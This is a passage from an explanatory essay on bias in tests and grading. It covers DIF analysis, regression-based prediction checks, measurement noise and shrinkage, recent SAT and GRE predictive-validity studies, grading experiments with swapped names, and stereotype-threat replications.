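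Lai and colleagues also analysed four questions from a depression scale, using estimates from samples of older people in China and the Netherlands. Chinese respondents scored much higher on one question than Dutch respondents with the same θ. With a cut-off that selects 14% of the two groups combined for help, the sensitivity for Dutch people was 45.6%. It would have been 60.9% if the questions had worked identically in both countries. Lai and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than an estimate of the scale's actual bias, but it shows how much a single question can affect the results of a short test.

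Longer tests give biases more opportunity to cancel out. In *Classification Accuracy of Multidimensional Tests*, Lai and Zhang (2021) extended the method to tests that measure several traits and weight them differently. In a hypothetical example, bias changes the selection rates of two equally qualified groups from 10% each to 13.4% and 6.7%. They also applied the method to a real 20-question personality test taken by 564 adults, where four questions gave women and men different average scores at the same level of the trait. If an employer used the test to select the top quarter, the bias would raise women's selection rate only from 25.2% to 26.0%. Men with the same distribution of traits as the women would be selected at 93.5% of the women's rate. The effects were larger for extraversion or neuroticism alone, because the biases on those two traits went in opposite directions.

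Removing every flagged question therefore doesn't always improve a test. Ozcan and Lai (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Deleting (or Retaining) a Biased Item*, point out that it can make the test fairer but less accurate, since a slightly biased question may still provide a lot of information about θ. Most researchers don't weigh this trade-off. Lai and colleagues found 79 articles that cited Millsap and Kwok and looked for this kind of bias in real data, but only one calculated the effect on selection.

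### Finding biased questions without anchors

All these calculations require estimates of the bias in each question, which the usual methods get by assuming that certain anchor questions are fair. Ouyang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Covariate-Adjusted and Interpretable Generalized Factor Model*, developed a method that does not require choosing anchors. Their model extends the equation above to several abilities and several background characteristics, such as sex and type of school. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method gives valid significance tests for each question.

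Without further conditions, the model has many solutions that fit equally well. The method in effect chooses the one with the smallest total bias, measured as the sum of the absolute values of the c_j. If all questions have the same a, this amounts to assuming that the median question is fair. The assumption is reasonable when few questions are biased, or when about as many favour a group as disfavour it. But if a is 1 and three of five questions have a c of −0.5 while the other two are fair, the method would estimate B's θ half a unit too low and classify the three biased questions as fair and the two fair ones as favouring B.

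Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to 6,063 students in Taipei who took PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds. There were 194 questions in mathematics, reading and science, and each student answered only some of them. After correcting for testing so many questions at once, they found ten on which girls and boys with the same estimated abilities performed significantly differently. Seven favoured boys and three favoured girls. On a question about the extinction of the dinosaurs, 50% of boys and 36% of girls earned full credit. Of two questions about comparing light bulbs, one favoured boys and the other favoured girls.

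Allowing for ability changed the results considerably. When Ouyang and colleagues left it out, they found far too many questions that seemed to favour students from either public or private schools, and none that showed a difference between rural and urban schools. When they included it, they found six questions that differed between public and private schools and five that differed between rural and urban ones. They suggest that biased questions may contribute to the usual gaps between girls and boys. This seems unlikely to explain much of the mathematics gap here, because only two mathematics questions showed a significant difference, one favouring girls and the other boys. In their simulations, biased questions were harder to detect when background characteristics were more strongly correlated with ability, which is when people are most likely to suspect a test of bias.

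A significant difference also does not prove that a question is unfair. Ackerman and Ma (2025) explain in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* that DIF can arise when questions require different mixtures of abilities and the groups differ in those abilities. If boys know more physics and girls more biology, physics questions will seem to favour boys when students with the same total science score are compared. Whether this is bias depends on how much physics a science test should include.

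### Bias shared by every question

The earlier point that a bias shared by every question looks like a lower θ follows directly from the equation for a single question. If every question is harder for B by the equivalent of k units of θ, then c_j = −k a_j and

w = d_j + a_j θ − k a_j G = d_j + a_j (θ − kG).

The right-hand side also describes a perfectly fair test taken by a group whose θ is lower by k. Matching people on their total scores doesn't help, because the bias has lowered B's totals too, so a member of B will be compared with less able members of A. Distinguishing bias from a difference in θ requires an outside assumption, such as that most questions are fair or that the groups have equal θ.

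A clean result does rule out some kinds of bias. If a quarter of the questions use the notation that Maya's school never taught, students like her will do worse on those questions than on the rest, and a large enough study should detect the difference. It would detect nothing if every question used the notation, or if anxiety about the exam lowered her performance equally throughout. ETS's screening is therefore good evidence that few SAT questions were much harder for black students than their scores on the rest of the test would predict, but not that the gap between black and white students' average scores equals the gap in their average θ.

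Even if no question shows DIF, the same score can predict different college grades in different groups. Millsap's proof implies that it usually will if the groups differ in θ. Dorans himself calls DIF "the wrong tool for assessing the fairness of test score use" and recommends checking scores against students' later performance.

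## Studies that compare scores with later performance

Researchers who check a test against later performance mostly follow a procedure from the 1960s. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) compared Black and white students at three racially integrated colleges by fitting a line for each group to predict college grades from SAT scores. The lines did not differ significantly at the two colleges in the east. They did at the third, in the southwest, where Black students earned lower grades than their scores predicted. Cleary concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in favour of Black students at that college.

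### Cleary's test

Researchers now usually fit a single equation to everyone:

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG + error.

Y is the criterion, X is the score, and G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the same line fits both groups and the test passes. If only b₂ differs from zero, the lines are parallel but one is higher than the other. If b₃ differs from zero, the lines have different slopes, so an extra point on the test goes with a larger increase in Y in one group than in the other.

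The early worry was underprediction, which would mean that colleges were turning away Black students who would have done better than their scores suggested. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, repeated Cleary's comparison at 13 colleges, particularly to look for underprediction. But studies have usually found overprediction. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) reports that most psychologists in the field agree that the slopes are the same and that, when the lines differ, the minority group's line is lower. Studies of employees and students support this view, including some from the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa.

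Aguinis and colleagues doubt the claim about slopes because few studies were large enough to detect a difference. In several reviews of research on hiring tests, the median sample was between about 70 and 110 people. They calculate that even a study of 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers had only a 10% chance of detecting a slope difference as large as the one in its own data. The finding of overprediction is more solid, but an unbiased test would normally produce it too.

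### How noise produces overprediction

Millsap's result implies that shrinkage makes an unbiased test overpredict the grades of a lower-scoring group. To see by how much, suppose the two groups again have means of 1000 and 1100, and the test has a reliability of 0.8. In both groups, a student with a θ of 1100 has an expected grade average of 3.0, and every further 100 points of θ add 0.2.

Among students who score 1300, the expected θ is 1240 in one group and 1260 in the other, so their expected grades are 3.28 and 3.32. The gap is 0.04 at every score, so a line fitted to the higher-scoring group overpredicts the other group's grades by 0.04.

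Robert Linn and Charles Werts pointed out this problem in 1971, using examples and graphs. In a companion report, *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement* (1971), they warned more generally that researchers who ignore measurement error when they adjust for a variable can reach the wrong conclusions. Aguinis and colleagues later calculated how often noise would mislead someone using Cleary's test. They assumed a reliability of 0.8, a gap of one standard deviation between the groups' mean scores, a correlation of 0.5 between scores and job performance, and a minority group that made up a fifth of the people. A researcher would find a significant difference between the lines 12% of the time with 250 people and 46% of the time with 1,500, instead of the 5% that the significance test is supposed to allow. Larger studies make the mistake more likely because they measure the gap between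 the lines more precisely.

The lower-scoring group will get slightly lower grades than the other group's line predicts, and a college that only wants accurate forecasts should allow for this gap. But the gap does not show that the test gives the group's members higher scores than they deserve.

We can estimate how much overprediction noise should cause. If D is the gap between the groups' mean scores, an unbiased test should overpredict by

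fitted slope × (1 − ρ)/ρ × D.

In the example, the fitted slope is 0.16 grade points per 100 points of score, lower than the true 0.2 because noise flattens the line. The formula gives 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. Researchers can compare this amount with the overprediction they find.

### Predicting scores from grades

Michael Birnbaum described the reverse comparison, between the test scores of students who did equally well at college. This comparison can't reliably show whether the test underrated anybody, because college grades are noisy too, so shrinkage applies again.

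Assume that half the variance in college grades within each group reflects θ and the rest is noise. Among students with the same college grades, the expected θ of those in the lower-scoring group is then (1 − 0.5) × 100 = 50 points lower. The test has no bias, so their average score is also 50 points lower. An analyst who treated college grades as a measure of true ability would conclude that the test underestimates this group by 50 points. If the analyst instead ran Cleary's test on the same data, they would conclude that the scores favour this group, because its members get lower grades than others with the same scores, by the amount expected from a 20-point difference in θ.

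The apparent bias against the group is usually the larger of the two, because college grades are usually a noisier measure of θ than a long test. So people on either side of a dispute about a test can find a regression that supports them.

Borsboom and colleagues think a measurement model resolves the contradiction, because it treats the test score as a result of θ and not the other way round. Kane and Mroch (2020), in *Orthogonal Regression, the Cleary Criterion, and Lord's Paradox*, compare ordinary regression with orthogonal regression, which allows for errors in both variables, and stress that the two methods are suited to different questions. An admissions office that wants to forecast grades needs the ordinary regression of grades on scores. Neither that regression nor its reverse can show whether equally able students got equal scores, because both leave out θ.

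### How much overprediction remains

In the study of 176 American colleges described earlier, about three quarters of the significant group differences in predicted college grades remained after the correction for noise. This count does not show how large the differences are.

A more recent study gives the sizes. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, used records of 14,620 students who entered several of these colleges between 2017 and 2023. ("Ivy-Plus" means the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford.) They compared the first-year grades of students with the same SAT score, or the equivalent on the rival ACT test, adjusting for school grades and many background characteristics. The results for students with a score of 1400 were:

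| Group | First-year grades compared with other students | Gain in grades per 100 SAT points, this group | Gain in grades per 100 SAT points, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged high schools | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.097 | 0.115 |
| Low-income families | −0.04 | 0.089 | 0.109 |
| First generation at college | −0.07 | 0.079 | 0.112 |
| Underrepresented minorities | −0.11 | 0.104 | 0.108 |

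Friedman and colleagues conclude that the scores show no "calibration bias" against disadvantaged students, since none of these groups did better than its scores predicted. The evidence against underprediction is fairly strong, because even for students from less advantaged high schools, where the estimate is least precise, the data are hard to reconcile with underprediction of more than about 20 SAT points.

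But the scores are not equally calibrated for everyone either. A difference of 0.11 is about as large as the difference between two students 100 SAT points apart. Noise in the test explains little of it. With a reliability of 0.8 and a gap of 100 points between the groups' mean scores, the formula gives about 0.03. To produce the whole 0.11, the gap would have to be about 400 points, which is the entire distance from 1200 to a perfect score. (This is a rough calculation, because it ignores the study's other adjustments.)

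Something else must account for most of the difference. Minority students may have had less preparation in areas the SAT doesn't cover, or more paid work and less support during their first year. Their lecturers may have graded them too harshly. Admissions could also have caused the difference. The colleges could still consider race when they admitted these students, and they read letters and essays that the researchers did not have. If they accepted minority applicants with somewhat weaker letters at a given score, those students would on average do worse than others with the same score.

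An extra 100 SAT points go with 0.11 more grade points for most students but only 0.08 more for those whose parents did not go to college. For this group, overprediction grows from about 0.04 at a score of 1300 to 0.10 at 1500. Noise flattens the fitted line, so the smaller slope may mean that the test measures first-generation students less precisely, as in the models of unequal noise. The pattern could also arise if something at college holds back the strongest of these students.

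### Three recent studies

The same paper by Friedman and colleagues has been influential for its finding that test scores predict first-year college grades much better than school grades do. Students with a perfect test score of 1600 earned first-year grades 0.43 points higher than similar students with 1200. Students with a perfect school average of 4.0 earned grades less than 0.1 points higher than those with 3.2, although among applicants the difference between 3.2 and 4.0 is about as large as the difference between 1200 and 1600. By the paper's measure, test scores are four times as predictive as school grades. Test scores alone explain 19% of the variance in first-year grades, school grades alone explain 5%, and adding school grades to test scores barely raises the 19%.

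Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, found nearly the reverse. Among students who entered a large urban public system between 2010 and 2019, a difference of one standard deviation in school grades was four to six times as predictive of graduating within six years as the same difference in SAT scores. When they forecast the results of students who entered from 2020 to 2024, leaving out test scores reduced accuracy relatively little.

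Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, examined 13,092 applications to a master's programme in public policy, whose applicants took the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Their baseline model predicted applicants' grades from their undergraduate averages and the strength of their universities. Adding GRE scores raised the share of variance explained from 18% to 35%. They then simulated admitting the top 20% of applicants by predicted grade. Including GRE scores raised the average grade of the admitted class only from 3.58 to 3.63.

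| | Friedman and colleagues | Joyce and colleagues | Gaebler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 14,620 students at several Ivy-Plus colleges | Students at a large urban public system | 13,092 applicants to a master's programme, of whom 2,159 enrolled |
| Criterion | First-year grades | Graduation within six years | Grades in required first-semester economics and statistics |
| Result | Test scores four times as predictive as school grades | School grades four to six times as predictive as test scores | Variance explained rises from 18% to 35%, class average from 3.58 to 3.63 |

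All three results could be correct. They concern different students and different outcomes, and the third also asks a different question.

### Students whom a college has already selected

A college can observe later performance only for the students it admits, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. This effect is known as range restriction. Suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with college grades among all applicants, and so explain 25% of the variance in grades. A college admits mainly high scorers, and its students' scores are half as spread out as its applicants' scores. The formula for selection on the test alone gives a correlation of 0.28 among its students, so scores explain only 8% of the variance in their grades. The test is no worse, since a 100-point difference in scores still predicts the same difference in grades. The correlation is lower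 because fewer students differ by that much.

School grades are less useful for predicting performance at elite colleges because they vary so little among the students there. Elaine Allensworth, whose research on Chicago students found that school grades predicted graduation much better than ACT scores did, explained the difference in The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024). She wrote that students at Ivy-Plus colleges often have almost identical, near-perfect school grades, whereas her study looked at high-school students before colleges had selected them. The 4.0 maximum also hides real differences, since a student who could have coped with much harder courses gets the same 4.0 as one who just managed an A in every course. Similarly, the University of California (2020) reported that the SAT was gaining in relative importance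 as school grades became more alike.

Another problem arises at colleges that select on several things at once. A student admitted with a low score must have had some other strength, such as an outstanding letter. She may do better at college than her score suggests, which makes the score look less useful among admitted students than it is among all applicants. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it would not affect their comparison if it distorted the results for test scores and school grades equally. The distortion may not be equal, because at a college where nearly everyone has close to a 4.0, a student with a 3.2 probably had some very unusual strengths.

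School grades also mean different things at different schools. When Friedman and colleagues compared only students from the same high school, the increase in college grades associated with an extra point in school grades rose from 0.10 to 0.15 points, while the increase associated with 100 more SAT points fell slightly. City Journal's *Which Colleges Need Standardized Tests the Most?* (2026) reports a similar result from the public system, where the lead of school grades over test scores as a predictor grew when the model accounted for the high school. In the data of Gaebler and colleagues, undergraduate averages explained 8% of the variance alone and 18% when combined with information about the universities. Much of the noise in grades therefore comes from grading standards common to a whole institution, as in the earlier example of the generous school, and a college that knows the institutions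 can remove some of it.

### What counts as success

City Journal also gives figures for college grades in the public system. With both measures in the model, an increase of one standard deviation in school grades was associated with 0.36 more grade points at college, and the same increase in test scores with 0.14 more. School grades are therefore about two and a half times as predictive as test scores of college grades there, but four to six times as predictive of graduation. The choice of criterion explains only part of the difference from Friedman and colleagues' results, because the two studies also differ on college grades.

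School grades may predict graduation better than test scores do because grades partly reflect how regularly a student attends. Everyone who takes the SAT is present that day, as Friedman and colleagues remark, but finishing a degree requires attending for years. Graduation would be a poor criterion at Ivy-Plus colleges because nearly everyone there graduates.

Tests have a larger role when the outcome is low performance in first-year college mathematics. *Using SAT Math Scores to Identify Risk of Low Performance*, a College Board study of 57 four-year colleges, found that SAT mathematics scores helped to identify students who got a D, failed or withdrew, even after school grades were taken into account. The scores distinguished these students better in 2023 than in 2018, particularly at more selective colleges. College Board owns the SAT, but the result is plausible because a mathematics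 test should be especially good at predicting results in mathematics.

A college would have to decide which of these outcomes it cares about before asking which measure predicts it best, but researchers often have to use whatever outcome is on record. John Friedman told The College Fix that his team used first-year grades because those were the grades it could get in comparable form from several colleges. He added that later grades within individual colleges showed the same broad pattern.

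### Better predictions and similar decisions

Gaebler and colleagues consider a step that the other two studies leave out, which is whether a better prediction changes the admission decision. A college needs to know which applicants belong in the top 20%, not exactly how well each would do. If a test score changes an applicant's predicted grade from 3.2 to 3.0, or from 3.8 to 3.9, the prediction may improve but the decision stays the same. Decisions change mostly for applicants near the cut-off, who are similar to each other.

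They express this in a formula. Let r₀ and r₁ be the correlations between predicted and actual grades without and with the test, let σ be the standard deviation of grades, and let p be the share of applicants admitted. If everything follows normal curves, the test raises the average grade of the admitted class by

σ × (r₁ − r₀) × k(p),

where k depends only on the share admitted. It is 1.4 when a college admits 20% of applicants and 2.1 when it admits 5%. The formula uses correlations, while researchers usually report their squares. Raising the explained variance from 18% to 35% sounds like a doubling, but the correlation goes only from 0.43 to 0.59.

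Whether the resulting gain of 0.05 grade points is small depends on what it is compared with. The two policies lead to different decisions for 13.4% of applicants. Half of these applicants get in only when the college considers the GRE, and they make up a third of the class. The whole gain comes from that third, so these students would earn grades about 0.15 points higher on average than the students they replace. Grades also vary little in the two courses, where most students get a B+ or an A− and very few get less than a B−. Even a considerable difference in ability may therefore change a student's grade by only a fraction of a point.

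The gain is smaller when the college has better information of other kinds. Gaebler and colleagues used language models to extract 396 measures from transcripts, letters, résumés and essays, such as whether an applicant had taken microeconomics and how strongly a referee praised her quantitative skills. Adding the GRE to a model with these measures raised the explained variance from 24% to 35% and the class average by only 0.03. This weakens Friedman and colleagues' conclusion that test scores provide information "not available elsewhere in the application file". Their models included school averages and background characteristics, but not the courses students had taken or what teachers wrote about them.

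According to the formula, however, a test could matter much more at an Ivy-Plus college. In the data of Friedman and colleagues, adding test scores to school grades raises the explained variance from 5% to 19%, which raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.43. First-year grades have a standard deviation of 0.47. If the college admits 5% of its applicants, the gain would be about 0.2 grade points, four times the gain in the master's programme. This figure is rough because the correlations come from enrolled students, so range restriction has probably lowered them, and because the baseline is school averages alone, which makes the test look more useful than it would be alongside a full application. Gaebler and colleagues themselves say that tests may be more informative for college applicants with near-perfect grades, and more important at very selective colleges.

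Their study has its own selection problem, because only 2,159 of the applicants enrolled and the researchers had to estimate what grades the other 10,933 would have earned. They found much the same pattern when they used only the enrolled students, or only applicants who resembled those students. But nobody can check the estimates for applicants who were unlike anyone the programme admitted.

### College grades as another noisy score

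All three studies treat performance at college as the truth when judging the test, but college grades have the same kinds of error as school grades. Nearly two thirds of first-year grades in the Ivy-Plus data are an A or an A−, so many students are close to the maximum and their grades cannot show how much they differ. Gaebler and colleagues at least avoid differences in course choice by using two courses that everyone has to take.

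Noise in college grades makes the test look less predictive but does not create overprediction, because it averages out among students with the same score. Bias in college grades is more serious. Suppose that the test takes u points off the score of everyone in group B, that the college takes v grade points off their grades, and that each point of θ is worth β grade points. The two groups' scores are equally reliable, and D is again the gap between their mean scores, with B's the lower. Then among people with the same score,

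B's average grade − A's average grade = βu − v − β(1 − ρ)D.

The first term arises because B's members are abler than their scores suggest, and the second because the college also underrates them. The third is the effect of noise. A researcher can estimate it, since D can be observed in the scores and repeated testing can give the reliability. Adding it back to the observed difference leaves βu − v. Cleary's test therefore cannot measure the test's bias, only how it compares with the college's.

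In the example with means of 1000 and 1100, β is 0.2 grade points per 100 points and the third term is 0.04. The test predicts equally well for both groups whenever βu − v is 0.04. This would happen if the test took 20 points off B's scores and the college graded everyone fairly. It would also happen if the test took off 100 points and the college took 0.16 grade points off B's grades, in which case two serious biases would hide each other. Or the test could be unbiased and the college 0.04 grade points too generous to B. In all three cases, someone with only the scores and grades would see the same prediction line for both groups.

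The second case is plausible because tests and colleges can share a bias. If the test and Maya's lecturers both use notation that her school never taught, her score and her first-year grades will both be lower, so the score will predict the grades well. Whether this counts as bias depends on which of the earlier readings of θ we choose. Friedman and colleagues say explicitly that they are measuring academic preparation, and that unequal schools and neighbourhoods affect it.

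Timing raises a similar difficulty. Borsboom and colleagues object that using prediction as a standard of fairness requires researchers to choose an outcome and when to measure it, and that these choices are to a significant extent arbitrary. If students like Maya catch up by their final year, as in the earlier example, whether the test looks biased depends on the date chosen.

The equation does limit what people can believe about v if they hold a view about u. Minority students at the Ivy-Plus colleges earned grades 0.11 lower than others with the same score, and noise might account for 0.03 of that. Someone who thinks that bias in the SAT lowered their scores by 50 points must also think that their college grades were about 0.15 lower than their ability warranted, whether because of marking, money worries or anything else that affected them more than other students. Differences in how the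 colleges selected them could also make up part of that amount. Someone who thinks that the SAT was unbiased needs to explain only about 0.08. Neither view is absurd, and more records of scores and grades would not decide between them. Testing whether markers underrate a group requires other evidence, such as the marks given to the same work under different names.

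## Experiments that hold the work or the student fixed

When two teachers mark the same essay, the ability of the student who wrote it cannot explain a difference between the marks. If the marks are X₁ and X₂, then

X₁ − X₂ = (bias₁ − bias₂) + (noise₁ − noise₂).

Subtracting one mark from the other cancels the latent qualification θ, so researchers can study marking errors without knowing θ. It also cancels any error that both marks share. If both teachers take off five points for an unfamiliar dialect, the difference between their marks does not reveal the penalty.

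### One script and many markers

In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott, researchers in Wisconsin, had 147 high-school English teachers mark the same two papers. Marks for the first ranged from 64 to 98 out of 100, according to Thomas Guskey's account, quoted in *The world has changed since 1912, but have our grading practices?* (Townsley, 2013). Starch and Elliott expected more agreement in mathematics. According to Meadows and Billington's review of research on marking, the pair found even less, and blamed this partly on some teachers taking marks off for untidy work while others ignored it.

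Teachers do not obviously agree on grades more than they did a century ago. In *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, Brimi repeated the experiment with 90 teachers from one American school district who had all just been trained in the same scheme for assessing writing. The 73 who marked the paper out of 100 gave it scores from 50 to 96.

Ranges exaggerate disagreement, because one eccentric teacher can set either end and more markers produce a wider range. If the marks follow a normal curve, 147 markers should typically span about 5.3 standard deviations and 73 markers about 4.8. Dividing the reported ranges by these figures gives standard deviations of roughly 6 or 7 marks in 1912 and 10 marks in Brimi's study. These are still large errors for a single essay. In a class where the true quality of the essays has a standard deviation of 10 marks, equally large marker noise would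 give a single mark a reliability of 0.5. Averaging it with a second, independent mark would raise the reliability to 0.67.

Some of the disagreement is about standards. *What We Know About Grading* describes an early study that examined four possible sources of disagreement. The two largest were the weight teachers gave to things like content and form, and their inability to distinguish papers of similar merit. Differences between teachers' standards had some influence, and differences between schools' standards had none. In 1915 Starch had teachers sort work into five categories with a fixed share in each, which prevents any teacher from being generally harsh or lenient. The average variability fell from 4.2 marks to 2.8. Because variance is proportional to the square of the spread, it fell by a little over half.

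A teacher who cares about spelling and one who cares about argument are estimating different things, so their disagreement about content and form is not really error. Averaging their marks gives a compromise between two definitions of θ. Even perfect agreement would not show that the definition was a good one. *Item level examiner agreement*, a paper on British exam marking, points out that reliability limits the validity of marks but does not guarantee it.

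### One script under different names

Researchers can look for bias against a group by keeping an exam the same and changing what the marker believes about the student who wrote it. Hanna and Linden (2012), in *Discrimination in Grading*, recruited teachers in India (120, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Grading in India*) to mark exams, and randomly assigned an age, sex and caste to each exam's cover sheet. Random assignment made the exams labelled as lower-caste as good on average as the others, but the teachers marked them 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower.

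Hanna and Linden think this looks like statistical discrimination, in which people use a group's average to judge an individual. Kelley's formula shows how that could happen. Suppose teachers believe that lower-caste pupils are half a standard deviation weaker on average, and assume their own reading of a script has a reliability of 0.9. They would mark these pupils down by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations, which is in the middle of the range Hanna and Linden found.

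The details fit this explanation less well. If reliability is the same for both castes, the formula takes the same amount off every script. But J-PAL reports some evidence that a lower-caste label lowered the marks of weak exams and raised those of strong ones, as if teachers thought lower-caste pupils varied more. The overall penalty came from lower-caste teachers, while higher-caste teachers seemed not to discriminate, so simple favouritism towards one's own group is an unlikely explanation.

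If markers use group averages, a college that applied Kelley's formula to their marks would count the group average twice, once in the mark and once in the adjustment.

*Discrimination by Teachers*, by Ramachandran, Rustagi and Soldani, reports a much larger penalty in another Indian experiment. Teachers marked an exam of equal quality 0.29 standard deviations lower when it carried a lower-caste surname, and those with biased attitudes and beliefs tended to give lower-caste pupils worse marks. The estimates may differ because a surname affects teachers differently from a caste printed on a cover sheet, or because the two groups of teachers differed. The gap matters if, for example, a school rewards the top 10% of exams. A penalty of 0.05 standard deviations would cut the share of a group that wins from 10% to about 9%, and a penalty of 0.29 would cut it to about 6%.

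The instructions that markers get may matter as much as who they are. *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Quinn, 2021) describes a web survey in which teachers assessed one of two versions of a child's writing, one mentioning the name Dashawn and the other Connor. White teachers were 8 percentage points less likely to say that the Dashawn version was at grade level, according to The Hechinger Report. When teachers used a rubric, a list of criteria for how well the child had recounted an event, the difference disappeared. About 37% of them said that the writing met the criteria, according to Education Week (2020).

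Quinn concludes that schools should set specific criteria in advance. This seems sensible, but the rubric may either have left less room for prejudice or have changed what teachers were judging. Deciding whether writing is "at grade level" leads a teacher to think about the child and how other children of that age write, while the rubric covers only the text. If the second explanation is right, a teacher's beliefs about groups might affect judgments again as soon as the teacher has to assess the child, for example when deciding who should join an advanced class.

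The Hechinger Report also says that teachers of colour and men each marked the two versions about the same. The survey had only about 1,500 teachers, so this does not show that either group is unbiased.

If a quarter of them were teachers of colour, the estimate for that group would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a bias as large as the white teachers' could easily have gone undetected.

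Name experiments give the clearest evidence of score bias in marking, because only the name differs. They test only marking, though. If Maya's school never taught her to structure an essay, her script will be weaker under any name. The markers also don't know the pupils, whereas most school grades come from teachers who know them well.

### One student, marked with and without a name

Economists study real grades by comparing two marks for the same student, one from a teacher who knows her and one from a marker who does not. Victor Lavy did this in a 2008 study of Israel's school-leaving exams. Each student's own teacher marked one exam, and outsiders who did not know the student's identity marked another on the same material. In every subject he examined, boys did worse relative to girls when their own teachers marked them.

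Simon Burgess and Ellen Greaves (2013) compared English teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds with national tests marked by outsiders. Compared with the tests, teachers tended to rate Black Caribbean and Black African pupils lower relative to white pupils, and Indian and Chinese pupils higher. In French middle schools, Camille Terrier (2020) found that teachers' marks favoured girls in mathematics compared with anonymous tests. She estimated that this favouritism accounted for 21% of boys' decline relative to girls in mathematics during those years, so the marks seem to have affected later learning.

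None of these studies shows which mark is closer to θ. Take the gap between two groups' average marks, once for the teacher and once for the anonymous exam. Then

teacher gap − exam gap = (teacher bias − exam bias) + gap in skills that only the teacher sees.

Suppose girls are 0.1 standard deviations ahead of boys in their teachers' marks and 0.1 behind in the exam. The teachers may be adding 0.2 to the girls' marks. The exam may equally be lowering the girls' scores by 0.2, perhaps because its time pressure suits boys better. Or the girls may be better at long projects and class discussion, which the exam doesn't test. Whether those skills belong in the mark depends on how θ is defined. England's schools had to decide this in 2020, when the government cancelled exams and asked teachers to estimate grades.

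Researchers can narrow down the explanations for the gap by checking whether it depends on the teacher. Lavy found that it varied considerably with teachers' characteristics, which is hard to explain by the students' skills or behaviour. Marcos Rangel and Ying Shi (2026) report similar evidence from elementary schools, in a paper whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *Differing opportunity*. Some teachers begin their careers in classrooms where white pupils arrive with much higher scores than Black pupils. These teachers rate later cohorts of Black pupils more negatively relative to their white classmates. The later pupils were not in the teacher's first class, so the teacher's own beliefs are the likely cause. Burgess and Greaves propose a similar mechanism, in which teachers judge a pupil partly by how that pupil's ethnic group has done locally. In terms of Kelley's formula, the teachers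 are shrinking their estimates towards a group mean learned from a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

If researchers match pupils on the anonymous mark, shrinkage can again look like bias. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation and the exam's reliability is 0.85, a teacher who knew every pupil's θ exactly would appear to mark the lower-scoring group down by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 standard deviations, nearly the largest amount that Hanna and Linden found. Comparing the groups' average marks, as in the equation above, avoids this problem.

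### The same student under different conditions

Anonymous marking cannot help a student who performs below her ability in the exam room. Stereotype threat is the pressure people feel when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. If this pressure lowers performance throughout a test, it is a bias shared by every question, so studies of individual questions would miss it. An experiment can detect it by changing the test conditions.

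In the best-known study, from 1995, Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave Black and white Stanford students a hard test. They told some that it measured intellectual ability and others that it was just a problem-solving task. Black students did substantially worse than white students with the same SAT scores when told the test measured ability, and about as well when told it was a problem-solving task.

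*Latent Ability* (Walton and Spencer, 2009) drew a stronger conclusion, that ordinary grades and test scores understate the ability of stereotyped students. Gregory Walton and Steven Spencer compare such a student to a runner who ties a race while facing a headwind that the other runner doesn't face, and who should win when the wind drops. They combined experiments on 18,976 students in five countries and found that when researchers reduced stereotype threat, stereotyped students did better than other students with the same past performance. Godsil, Banner and Kang (2012) presented this work to the US Supreme Court in *Brief of Experimental Psychologists as Amici Curiae*, filed in a case about race in admissions. They put the difference at 0.18 standard deviations in laboratory studies and 0.17 in field experiments, and equated the first figure with 62 points on the SAT, which was then scored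 out of 2400.

On the total score used in the earlier examples, which has a standard deviation of 200, a bias of that size would come to 36 points, more than the 20 needed to erase the difference between the two applicants who scored 1300. Most of the racial gap would still be unexplained. Inside Higher Ed reported Walton and Spencer's estimates as 39 to 41 points for Black and Hispanic students, whose average scores were 199 and 148 points below those of white students. For women in mathematics, the estimate was 19 to 21 points of a 34-point gap with men.

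The headwind argument is unusually strong in one respect: shrinkage works against the result that Walton and Spencer report, because it makes members of a lower-scoring group do slightly worse on a second test than others with the same first score. But an intervention that removes a threat might also encourage students or improve their study habits. That would raise their performance above what their earlier ability would have produced, and the gain would look like hidden ability.

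Some of the supporting evidence in the brief is weaker. Black and Latino students in California did markedly worse on a high-stakes exit exam than white students with the same scores on a low-stakes test, which the brief attributes to greater threat. Shrinkage predicts a difference in the same direction even without threat. The brief also suggests that greater threat is one reason stereotyped students get lower grades at later stages of education than others with equal scores, the familiar pattern of overprediction.

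### Preregistered replications

Many of the early experiments were small, and journals may have preferred to publish positive results. Researchers have since run larger experiments, fixing the methods and analyses in advance. *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (Flore, Mulder and Wicherts, 2018) tested 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14 in their classrooms, after telling some that boys and girls had performed differently on the test and others that they had performed equally. *Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026) used eight laboratories to repeat a 2005 study by Johns, Schmader and Martens.

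| | Girls or women tested | Effect of threat on their scores, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2005 study | 45 | −0.82 | −1.45 to −0.18 |
| Flore and colleagues | 1,036 | −0.05 | −0.18 to 0.07 |
| Stoevenbelt and colleagues | 822 | −0.006 | −0.15 to 0.14 |

Both teams found that girls or women scored 0.37 standard deviations lower than boys or men, but neither found that stereotype threat contributed to the gap. Flore and colleagues also found no effect of the threat on the harder questions, or among girls who cared more about mathematics, identified more strongly with their gender or were more anxious.

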